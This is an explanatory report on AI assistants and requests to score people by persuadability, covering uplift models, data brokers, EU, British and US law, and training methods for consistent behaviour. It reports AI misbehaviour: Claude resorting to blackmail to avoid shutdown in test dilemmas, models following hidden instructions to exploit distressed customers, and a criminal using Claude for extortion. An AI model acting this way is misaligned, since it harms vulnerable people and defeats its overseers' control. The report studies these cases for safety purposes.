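In these cases, more sophisticated methods did not do more harm. The fraud lists needed only a response model, and the casino scheme needed only a record of spending. The most elaborate models were used to find students who might otherwise miss out on money for college. A ban on uplift modelling would mostly have stopped helpful work like this.

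| Case | Why the sender chose these people | What responding did for them | Could the sender tell them why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon's fraud clients | Likely to answer such letters | Cost them a fee | No |
| Casino VIP scheme | Spent heavily | Led to further losses | Only the flattering part |
| Personality-matched beauty advertisements | Liked certain pages | Got them a product | Yes, though it might unsettle them |
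| Financial-aid reminders | Had not yet renewed | Kept them on course for aid | Yes |
| Birmingham school clinics | Went to a school with many unprotected children | Protected them from measles | Yes |

The last column is a useful check because it is hard to fake. One of the New York texts to students read "our records show you haven't renewed", which was why they received it. A letter that began "You paid for a prize last year and never received it, so we thought of you" would ruin the fraud. But the check is not enough on its own. A casino can truthfully tell a heavy gambler that it values his custom, and he will still lose his money, so what happens to people who respond also matters.

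The use of psychological techniques does not separate acceptable from unacceptable targeting either. The New York messages were designed to trigger loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and one urged students not to miss out on "free money". The opt-out instructions also pressured students to stay: "Reply CANCEL if you don't want help setting yourself up for success." But the sender gave its name, the deadline was real, and a student who cancelled lost only the reminders. Someone who thinks all such pressure bypasses judgement will still object to these texts.

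Failing to check who is on a list can also cause harm. Sky Betting and Gaming's mailing list included 41,000 self-excluded gamblers, which could have happened without anyone intending it. An assistant that has the data can check for such people when it builds the ranking.

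## What an assistant adds to existing tools

Refusing a harmful request prevents harm only if the user cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. Campaigns can already buy lists of voters whom a vendor has labelled persuadable, and anyone can download free software for building uplift models. An assistant that explains the method or writes the code mostly saves its users time and money. It adds more when it searches thousands of people's messages for signs of weakness, or when it talks to people and persuades them itself. Current AI models can forecast an intervention's average effect quite well, but there is little evidence that they can predict which individuals will respond.

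### What campaigns can already buy

Most American states sell their voter files, at prices from nothing to several thousand dollars, according to Vottiv's *Voter Database Access Pricing*. Data firms sell fuller versions. TargetSmart, which supplies Democratic campaigns, covers 232.6 million registered voters. Its *The Best Data in Politics Is now even better* reports that an update before the 2026 elections raised the number with demographic data from 171.9 million to 210.3 million. The digital-rights group EFF reports that i360, a competitor, claims to have data on 220 million voters. Small campaigns may pay nothing. Privacy International's *Profiling and Elections* says the Republican National Committee gave the party's candidates free access to its database of 200 million voters.

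Many of these files come with persuasion scores. According to TargetSmart's *What the VoterBase Update Means for 2026 Campaigns*, the new consumer data feed directly into the firm's persuasion and turnout models. Simpli.fi's *Capturing the Power of Voter Data* explains that advertisers on the company's ad-buying platform can use persuasion scores from L2, another data firm, to choose audiences. Coefficient's *voter modeling* page advertises a more tailored service, in which the firm polls at least 1,500 voters, uses their answers to score everyone on the file, and exports lists with labels such as "Persuadable Voters" and "Message Movers". A custom model usually costs $25,000 to $50,000, according to The Campaign Workshop's *What Are Voter Models and How Are They Used?*, though the price of a voter file sometimes includes access to existing models.

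These scores may be worse than their names suggest. Coefficient's page, for example, describes a poll rather than a randomised trial. The underlying data also contain errors. Pew Research Center (2018) checked commercial voter files and found that the files gave the correct race for 74 to 85 percent of people, depending on the file.

Advertising platforms can find responsive people without giving the advertiser a list. Facebook's software tends to show each advertisement to the users it predicts will respond. EFF notes that a campaign on internet-connected televisions can reach one household but not the neighbours watching the same programme.

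### Explaining the method and writing the code

Uplift modelling is public knowledge. Singh designed the comparison of uplift models as a reproducible benchmark, using advertising records that anyone can download. Free packages such as Uber's CausalML and Microsoft's EconML can fit the models in a few lines of code, so an assistant's refusal would delay a competent programmer by perhaps an afternoon.

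Someone who cannot program loses more from a refusal, because they may have to pay a consultant instead. That person is more likely to be a school-board candidate or a clinic manager than a large bookmaker, which has its own analysts. Fraudsters hardly need the code, since a list of people who answered an earlier scam letter is enough for them.

Code also cannot replace a trial. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (2026) uses language models to rank customers by how they would respond to a discount, but still requires data from a randomised experiment. It also addresses a mistake beginners could easily make, which is to give the model text that reveals who got the discount, such as a customer's email thanking the shop for its offer. An assistant that spots such mistakes adds something a free package does not, but only for users who have run a trial.

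### Inferring traits from what people write

Language models have made it much cheaper to infer personal details from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 people's comments from the discussion site Reddit and asked it to guess attributes such as age, location and income. About 85 percent of the time, its first guess matched the answer that human readers had reached by studying the same comments. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 did this at about a hundredth of the cost of using human readers.

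Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that when Peters and Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge people's personalities from their Facebook posts, the results correlated with the people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. A later study with ChatGPT-4 found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach the most anxious fifth of a population and uses scores that correlate with anxiety at 0.3. If the scores and anxiety both follow a bell curve, about one third of the people chosen will belong to the most anxious fifth, compared with one fifth if the advertiser chose at random. The scores would help an advertiser targeting a million people, but they are poor evidence about any one person.

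Conversation may reveal more than old posts do. *The AI interviewer* cites work in which language models inferred personality from free-form chats better than earlier specialised methods. Writing can also reveal cognitive ability. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) trained a model on short essays that children wrote at age 11 about their hopes for the future. The model predicted the children's cognitive ability about as well as their teachers' assessments did. Its training required thousands of known outcomes, so a user could not get the same result by pasting an essay into a chatbot.

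Data firms already sell guesses about what people believe. EFF lists categories from the data firm L2 such as "Voter Fraud Belief", and when EFF requested data from a political broker, it found a column for belief in the QAnon conspiracy theory. But these firms work mainly from public records and consumer data, and don't have a company's private messages. A betting firm has its customers' emails and support chats, and some customers will have written that they are in debt, recently divorced or unable to sleep. Finding those messages used to take a team of readers or a crude keyword search. An assistant could read every email and chat in an hour and return a list of names, without having to infer anything subtle.

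### Predicting whom a message will move

Models have become good at forecasting average treatment effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's 862 forecasts for 21 papers had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers.

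A forecasting error of 0.053 standard deviations is impressively small but probably still too large for elections. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the error is about 2.7 percentage points, while calls and doorstep conversations near a general election gain less than 1 point on average. Forecasts may be more accurate for interventions with small effects, however, and part of the error comes from noise in the published results.

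A susceptibility score requires predicting how an effect *differs* between people, and models have been much weaker at this than at predicting average effects. In a 2024 test by Luke Hewitt and others, GPT-4's predictions of average effects in survey experiments correlated with the real ones at 0.85. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for differences by gender or ethnicity, and for field experiments. *The AI interviewer* describes a similar gap in a replication of 154 psychology experiments, where GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Both tests used GPT-4, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

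Predictions about individuals are also weak, even when the model has a lot of information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies and compared the twins' answers with the participants' own. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

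| Test | What the model predicted | Language model | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt | Average effects in new studies | Median error of 0.053 standard deviations | 0.082, from the average of other papers |
| Peng and colleagues | A person's answers in new studies | Accuracy of 0.748 with over 500 earlier answers | 0.746, from a model given only demographics |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) | Americans' answers to a national survey | Four models, none above 58.9% | 58.9%, from a table of answers by demographic group |
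| *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) | A person's stance on political questions | 58.8% with demographics and earlier beliefs | 58.0%, from models given only demographics |

To make a contact list, a model has to predict how one person's answer differs from another's. On that measure, the correlation between Peng and colleagues' twins and their human counterparts averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a well-known result that looks much better but uses a different measure. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, and models based on the interviews predicted their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A model can score well on that measure by predicting the popular answers.

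All of these individual tests concern what people think, but persuadability is about whether they would change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their opinion. The rest shifted a long way early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. This suggests that people differ a lot in how persuadable they are, at least in conversations, but the researchers sorted people into these groups after seeing how their opinions had changed.

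Moore and colleagues also asked language models to play the person being persuaded. The models were too easily persuaded when the other side just repeated its claim, and one model's belief jumped from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more structured simulation resisted such repetition but was barely better at reproducing how particular people had changed their minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that features such as the number of paragraphs swayed models' judgements of an argument but did little to predict people's. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a simulated population can also give realistic answers while getting treatment effects wrong.

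The decisive test would be to have a model rank people by treatment effect without trial data, then check the ranking against a randomised trial. None of these studies ran this test. For now, a persuadability score that an assistant produces from a voter file alone is a guess, and it may be no better than sorting by age and party.

### What campaigns and covert operations have done

A Washington Post analysis, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found that 39 congressional candidates in the 2026 American midterms reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Consultants told the Post that the true number of users was higher. In a survey of political consultants earlier that year, 57 percent used AI every day, mainly for internal tasks. The Post mostly describes campaigns using AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts, and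 its account does not show any campaign asking an assistant to score voters.

Some campaigns let AI talk to voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes text-message agents that hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. These agents may add more to voter targeting than any scoring model, because they cheaply collect information that canvassers used to gather at the door. For example, a voter who replies that she worries about the price of insulin gives the campaign better information than a data firm could infer from her shopping.

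There is less evidence of covert profiling. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The company reportedly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to help tailor propaganda to individuals. GoLaxy denied doing this kind of work, and the documents do not show that it ran a campaign in the United States. If the account is right, no refusal by an American developer would have stopped this work.

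Criminals have used American models too. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to attack at least 17 organisations. Claude analysed the organisations' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, then wrote threats designed to alarm each victim. Anthropic was able to close the accounts only because the criminal was using its service.

### Assistants that do the whole job

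An assistant that acts as an agent can give a campaign or a fraudster the work of a skilled team they could not otherwise afford, and a refusal withholds that work. Before releasing two models in spring 2026, Anthropic tested whether they could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its latest models refused nearly every task with their training and safeguards in place. With the safeguards removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction, but stronger models have appeared since.

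An agent that talks to people may not need a list of persuadable people either, because people tell it about their weaknesses. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants, each with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option it would not otherwise have recommended. In one example, an airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it, the model gave the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

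Fourteen of the models pushed the company's hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Twelve of the fourteen used customers' distress or money problems to push the goal. Among the nine models that anyone can download, the rate of exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points more when a customer mentioned financial strain than when a customer mentioned having plenty of money. The customers in this study were invented, but Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with real people. Advice from a chatbot with a hidden objective multiplied their odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, and they still rated the chatbot as helpful.

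Cost may limit how widely campaigns use agents for persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 by ordinary methods. It also found ordinary methods much easier to expand. A chatbot on a betting site does not have to find an audience, because its customers have already come to the site.

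### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers, limit what any one developer's refusal can achieve. The developer cannot close an account or monitor conversations, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on data from past experiments to predict how people would answer, and released the models with the code. The larger one matched the spread of people's answers 13 percent better than GPT-4o did. It predicts how a group's answers will be distributed, but does not identify which people in the group are persuadable.

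The effect of such substitutes on a refusal can be written as

c = 1 − s × q

where c is the share of harm that the refusal prevents, as in the break-even rule for helping on conditions. The share of harmful users who switch to another tool is s, and q is the share of the original harm that they can still do with it. If nine in ten switch to a tool that is 95 percent as harmful, the refusal prevents about 15 percent of the harm. If only three in ten switch, and the substitute lets them do half the harm, it prevents 85 percent.

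Nobody has measured s or q for contact lists, but both surely depend on the user. A foreign intelligence service can run its own models, so s is close to 1. A small-time swindler may give up, pay for a worse tool or try another chatbot. One developer's refusal therefore achieves much less if its competitors help, even if no open-weight models are available.

### What a refusal removes at each level

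| What the assistant would do | What a refused user can do instead | Harm that a refusal probably prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Explain uplift modelling | Read a published paper | Almost none |
| Write the model code | Use a free package, an open model or a consultant | Little |
| Score voters without trial data | Buy a vendor's persuasion scores | Little, since both are largely guesses |
| Score customers using trial data | Run the code on the same data | Little if the firm has an analyst, more if it does not |
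| Search private messages for signs of weakness | Use an open model or hire readers | Possibly much, especially with unskilled users |
| Contact people and adapt to their replies | Set up an open model or hire staff | Possibly much, because the assistant does the work |

If an assistant refuses to score the local campaign's voter file, the campaign will mostly rely on scores from its party or a vendor instead. Refusing to write a large betting firm's uplift model would have little effect on the firm, which would be affected more if the chatbot on its website would not press bonuses on customers who say they cannot stop gambling. The health department has the fewest alternatives, because no data broker sells it a list of parents who would welcome a nurse's call, and it cannot freely send children's vaccination records to any company that offers to make one.

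## What the law already restricts

The law doesn't stop every harmful use of persuadability scores, so an assistant can't simply follow it. European Union law comes closest, because it tightly restricts the data that campaigns may use to target voters online. But the main laws in the EU, Britain and the United States depend on the kind of data, the kind of message or the harm that follows, not on how persuadable someone is. Rules that would stop a political party from using a list of persuadable people may therefore not apply to a betting firm's list.

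### Online political advertising in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) took full effect on 10 October 2025. It allows campaigns to use personal data to target political advertisements online on three conditions:

1. The organisation responsible for the data collected them directly from the person.
2. The person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
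3. The targeting involves no profiling with "special categories" of data, which include political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and health.

The first condition rules out data bought from a broker. The third condition applies even if people consent, and it covers inferences as well as recorded facts. An analyst who infers people's politics from their shopping is therefore profiling them with sensitive data, even if the inferences are wrong or the data is labelled as something else. A score for who might switch to the Greens almost certainly reveals a political opinion, but a score for who would respond to a leaflet about bus routes may not.

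Targeting includes choosing who sees an advertisement, so the rule covers selection even when everyone selected gets the same message. It applies only online, so a list for door-to-door canvassers falls outside it, though general data-protection law still applies. Parties may also send newsletters to members and subscribers without meeting the three conditions, but they lose this exemption if they use personal data to choose which members or subscribers receive them.

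The largest platforms, Meta and Google, responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" for its decision to stop on 6 October 2025. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Google argued that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably. Neither company had to stop carrying all political advertisements, because the three conditions do not apply to those that use no personal data.

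Smaller companies had similar trouble. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, consulted them and others in March 2026 while drafting guidelines on the targeting rules. Its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records complaints that nobody offered a ready-made way to collect the separate consent, and that the easiest way to comply was to avoid political advertising altogether.

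Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the withdrawal of political ads from the major platforms hurt mainstream parties most. In the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election, the far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of political spending on those platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group thinks the loss of ads probably helped shape the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures show which parties had used the advertising they lost, but experiments suggest the ads would have moved few votes.

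### Political opinions and health records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies online and offline, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's preferences or behaviour, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. A susceptibility score fits that definition. Profiling is legal if the organisation has a lawful basis for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. But people can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any profiling behind it, and the organisation must then stop. American voters have no general right to object to campaigns using their data in this way.

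Political opinions and health data get stronger protection. An organisation may use them only under an exception, such as explicit consent or a national law that allows the use for public health. According to CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, the EU's highest court has extended this protection to data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait with sufficient likelihood.

But enforcement can be slow. In 2023 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that German parties had unlawfully targeted voters on Facebook during the 2021 federal election. Berlin's data-protection authority decided most of the cases on 24 September 2026, after Germany had held another federal election. It found that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left had broken the GDPR by targeting advertisements based on people's political interests (Rijo, 2026, *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left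 broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*). The AfD's case was still open.

The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, and from showing profiled advertisements to users they know with reasonable certainty to be children. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that the first ban applies even when the GDPR would allow the platform to use the data. But neither rule stops a betting firm from emailing bonuses to its own customers.

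The data-protection rules may change. In February 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, circulated a compromise text for amending the GDPR.

### Manipulation and vulnerability

Two bans in the EU's AI Act come closer to the moral arguments for refusing. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may market or use an AI system that does either of the following:

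- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

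The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a betting firm cannot excuse itself by saying that it never meant to target addicts. This largely settles whether intent matters, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies leave open. The firm could still argue that the harm was not significant, or that the ban does not cover its customers' vulnerability. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), severe debt can count as an economic situation. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it through deception may break the first ban. Addiction is not on the Act's list, so a gambler's protection may depend on whether the addiction counts as a disability or has left them in serious debt.

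The Commission's examples of exploitation include an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans, so choosing whom to target can be enough to break the law. An honest campaign is much less likely to break it, because a voter who changes her mind after reading a truthful leaflet has suffered no significant harm.

EU consumer law also forbids aggressive selling, which can include exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. But the rule applies only if the seller knows of the misfortune, so it is weaker than the AI Act against a firm that never checks its list.

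On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would extend the Digital Services Act's limits on profiled advertisements to all traders. The Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the relevant article omits it. The European Parliament and the Council still have to discuss the proposal.

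### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the 2024 regulation on political advertising. Registered parties receive the full electoral register. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets them use data about people's political opinions for campaigning without consent, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress or the person has told them in writing to stop.

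Britain is stricter about gambling. The Gambling Commission requires licensed firms to stop sending marketing and new bonus offers to customers who show strong signs of harm. This rule addresses the betting firm's list far more directly than the AI Act does.

In the United States, most states sell their voter files, and the First Amendment makes new limits on using them hard to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors who had not consented. Sales staff had used the records to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Political speech has stronger protection than drug marketing, so a consent rule like the EU's would probably fail too.

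The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A betting firm could argue that customers can ignore a bonus offer, but that argument is less convincing when the customer is addicted.

State privacy laws fill only some of the gaps. Colorado's law lets people opt out of targeted advertising, but defines it as advertising based on their activity across other companies' websites and apps. That definition excludes a betting firm's advertising based on its own records. People can also opt out of profiling for important decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs, but a bonus offer does not count as one of these decisions.

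Colorado requires consent for using sensitive data, which includes health conditions but not political opinions. A firm probably needs consent to label customers as addicted, but may not need it if its uplift model puts the same customers at the top of a list without labelling them.

### The three requests in the EU and Colorado

| Request | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign wants scores for named voters | Online advertising: unlawful without separate consent, and even with it if the scores reveal political opinions. Canvassing: the GDPR applies | Lawful |
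| Betting firm wants customers who will bet more after a bonus | Probably lawful for customers who have not objected, unless the list exploits a vulnerability and significant harm is likely | Mostly lawful |
| Health department wants families who would accept a vaccine after a call | Lawful if national law allows this use of health records | Lawful for a public-health agency |

Colorado and EU law differ most on the campaign's request. Anyone can buy Colorado's voter file, and the state's privacy law probably doesn't cover a school-board candidate, because it applies to organisations that do business there. In the EU, the same candidate could not use a bought file to target online advertisements, and would need an exception under the GDPR to canvass using any score that revealed voters' political opinions.

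The betting firm's position depends heavily on gambling rules, which vary across EU countries and American states. These rules often protect people who have formally excluded themselves from gambling, but many people with a gambling problem never do so.

The EU's political advertising rules do not apply to the health department, because they exempt official information from public authorities that is not designed to influence an election or legislation. The GDPR does apply, and the department would need a separate justification for using an added column of religions guessed from surnames. Colorado runs an immunisation registry that supports reminders, and parents can opt out of it. If federal health-privacy law covers the department, it needs a suitable contract with the AI company before uploading any child's records.

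### Should an assistant stop where the law stops?

Following the law would answer the complaint that nobody elected the developers, and users would not have to guess at a company's moral views.

But the law's strictness does not match the harm. In the EU, the clearest prohibition applies to the campaign, although political targeting usually persuades few voters and an honest message does them little harm. The betting firm's list could cost people their savings, but a regulator would have to show that the firm exploited a vulnerability the law recognises and that significant harm was likely.

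Enforcement also tends to come after the harm, as in the German cases. A fine in 2026 doesn't help voters whom a party unlawfully targeted in 2021. An assistant can decline to help before anyone has made a list of voters to target.

Often, little of the law applies to the assistant itself. Data-protection duties fall mainly on the organisation that decides how to use the data. An assistant can write code for an uplift model without processing any personal data, even if the user goes on to make an unlawful list of persuadable people.

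The law is therefore more useful as a minimum standard. An assistant should not help with a list that is plainly illegal under a legitimate law, but a legal list may still be harmful.

### Does weak law call for a stricter assistant?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that assistants should be strictest where the law is weakest because nothing else protects people there. Whether this follows depends on why the law is weak. Legislators may have thought the practice harmless, thought a ban would do more damage than the practice, failed to agree, or never considered the question. Only the last two explanations suggest that people lack protection they ought to have.

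American law on campaigns is weak, mostly deliberately, because courts distrust government control of political speech. Its weakness is therefore not evidence that campaign lists do harm. Colorado's exemption for a firm's own records mainly spares ordinary shops that email their customers. It doesn't imply that anyone judged it safe to send bonuses to problem gamblers, so a developer can refuse to help the betting firm without objecting to the exemption. The reason to refuse is the harm to gamblers, which would be an equally good reason if the law were strict.

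When Meta and Google faced unclear rules on political advertising, they dropped the whole category, including advertisements that the law allowed. A developer that treats legal uncertainty as a reason to refuse would be too strict in the same way, denying campaigns and clinics help that the law allows.

### When the assistant does not know the country

An assistant often cannot tell which law applies. The user's language is little help, and the user's location can be misleading because the EU's political advertising rules depend on where the audience is. A consultant in Denver who targets online political advertisements at Irish voters has to follow those rules. The GDPR can also apply to companies outside the EU that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, as well as to organisations based in the EU, wherever their customers live.

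The user's file may be a better guide, since a contact list usually includes addresses. But the assistant won't see any addresses if the user asks only for code or removes them first.

The assistant can ask where the people on the list live and how the campaign will contact them. It needs to know the contact method anyway to rank anyone. Applying the strictest law everywhere would deny the Colorado campaign help with something legal, while applying the loosest would help European campaigns break the law. If the user wants only code, the assistant can provide it and warn that targeting voters online in the EU requires their separate consent.

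An AI assistant doesn't need to know where gamblers live to refuse to rank them by how much more they will bet after a bonus, because people who cannot stop betting lose the same money wherever they are.

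## How to train and test consistent behaviour

A developer that wants its assistant to refuse the betting firm and help the health department has to get it to do both reliably, across millions of conversations in which people word the same request differently. Developers can train models to follow written rules most of the time, and the training seems to work better when it includes the reasons for a rule. But readers can learn little from published tests about how consistently any assistant handles requests to identify persuadable people, because the tests cover the subject only briefly or not at all.

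### From a written rule to behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge but no specific rules to follow. Developers then train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

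OpenAI uses the fine-tuning stage to teach models to reason over its rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Yuan and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Developers take a request and attach the written policy for its category, such as privacy, with an instruction to consult the policy.
2. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, throws out examples with unsafe answers.
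4. Developers remove the policy from the request and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

The new model learns to apply the policy even when nobody supplies its text. This works only if a policy exists. If the training examples treat one voter list as a privacy matter and a similar list as political persuasion, the model may learn two conflicting rules.

OpenAI's older reinforcement learning rewarded models for correctly deciding whether to answer or refuse. Its safe-completion method, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, also rewards partial help. One grader scores an answer's safety (s) from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness (h), giving credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is

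r = h × s

Invented scores for the betting firm's request show why OpenAI multiplies the two numbers instead of averaging them.

| Answer to the betting firm | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | h × s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks customers by how much more they will bet | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Describes the kinds of gambler who respond to bonuses | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
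| Declines, explains why and offers to check whether bonuses pay overall | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Averaging would give the harmful ranking almost as high a score as the bare refusal. Multiplying gives the harmful ranking a score of zero and makes the score for an open refusal with an alternative seven times that of the bare refusal.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then gave them about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. On 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the other version's 30 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. All the requests concerned illicit activity, erotic content, hate or private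 information, so the results are only indirect evidence about political targeting. The graders also saw only the request and the final answer, so they could not judge harm that comes later, as it often does with a contact list.

### Teaching the reasons

Training an AI assistant on examples of good behaviour may not be enough to make it behave well in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

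The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new answers under extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The answers in both sets avoided the bad action, but the new ones were more likely to explain why. After training on the new answers, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

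The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude produced them by writing scenarios based on sections of its constitution, drafting answers, and rewriting each answer while consulting the relevant section. Training on these conversations matched the best result from scenarios that resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Without the final rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

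A developer could write similar conversations about persuadable people. In one, a marketing analyst might notice that many of the customers at the top of her list deposit money at four in the morning, and ask whether to send the bonuses anyway. A good answer would explain that the customers who respond most may also lose the most. A model that has learned this reason might apply it to a mobile game that sells virtual coins, even if no training example mentions games. This is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues studied an AI agent's own misconduct, mainly in small and mid-sized Claude models, not requests for contact lists.

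### Pairs that differ in one feature

If every bookmaker in the training data gets a refusal and every clinic gets help, the model may learn to react to the words "bet" and "clinic". Contrast pairs, two requests that differ in a single feature, can prevent this. A developer can build them in four steps:

1. Write a realistic request for which the rules give a clear answer.
2. Change one morally relevant feature and leave everything else alone, including the length, tone and technical vocabulary.
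3. Write an answer to each request, with a reason that mentions the changed feature.
4. Add other pairs in which the change should make no difference, and give both requests the same answer.

| Original request | Changed request | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank gamblers by who will bet more after a bonus | Rank gamblers by who will accept a deposit limit | Yes |
| Rank families for a nurse's call about the measles vaccine | Rank families for a salesman's call about a fake measles cure | Yes |
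| Sort voters by the issues they raised with canvassers | Sort voters by anxiety inferred from their posts | Yes |
| Analyse a Democratic candidate's canvassing data | Analyse a Republican candidate's canvassing data | No |
| Find the voters who are most persuadable | Find the voters with the largest estimated treatment effects | No |

In these examples, one gambling request deserves help and one measles request deserves a refusal, so the subject alone no longer predicts whether the assistant should help. The last row covers users who avoid a refusal by switching to technical language.

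OpenAI already uses a related technique. Most examples in its Model Spec give a good and a bad answer to the same request, which is often close to the boundary between what models should and should not do (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Contrast pairs would add a similar request on the other side of that boundary.

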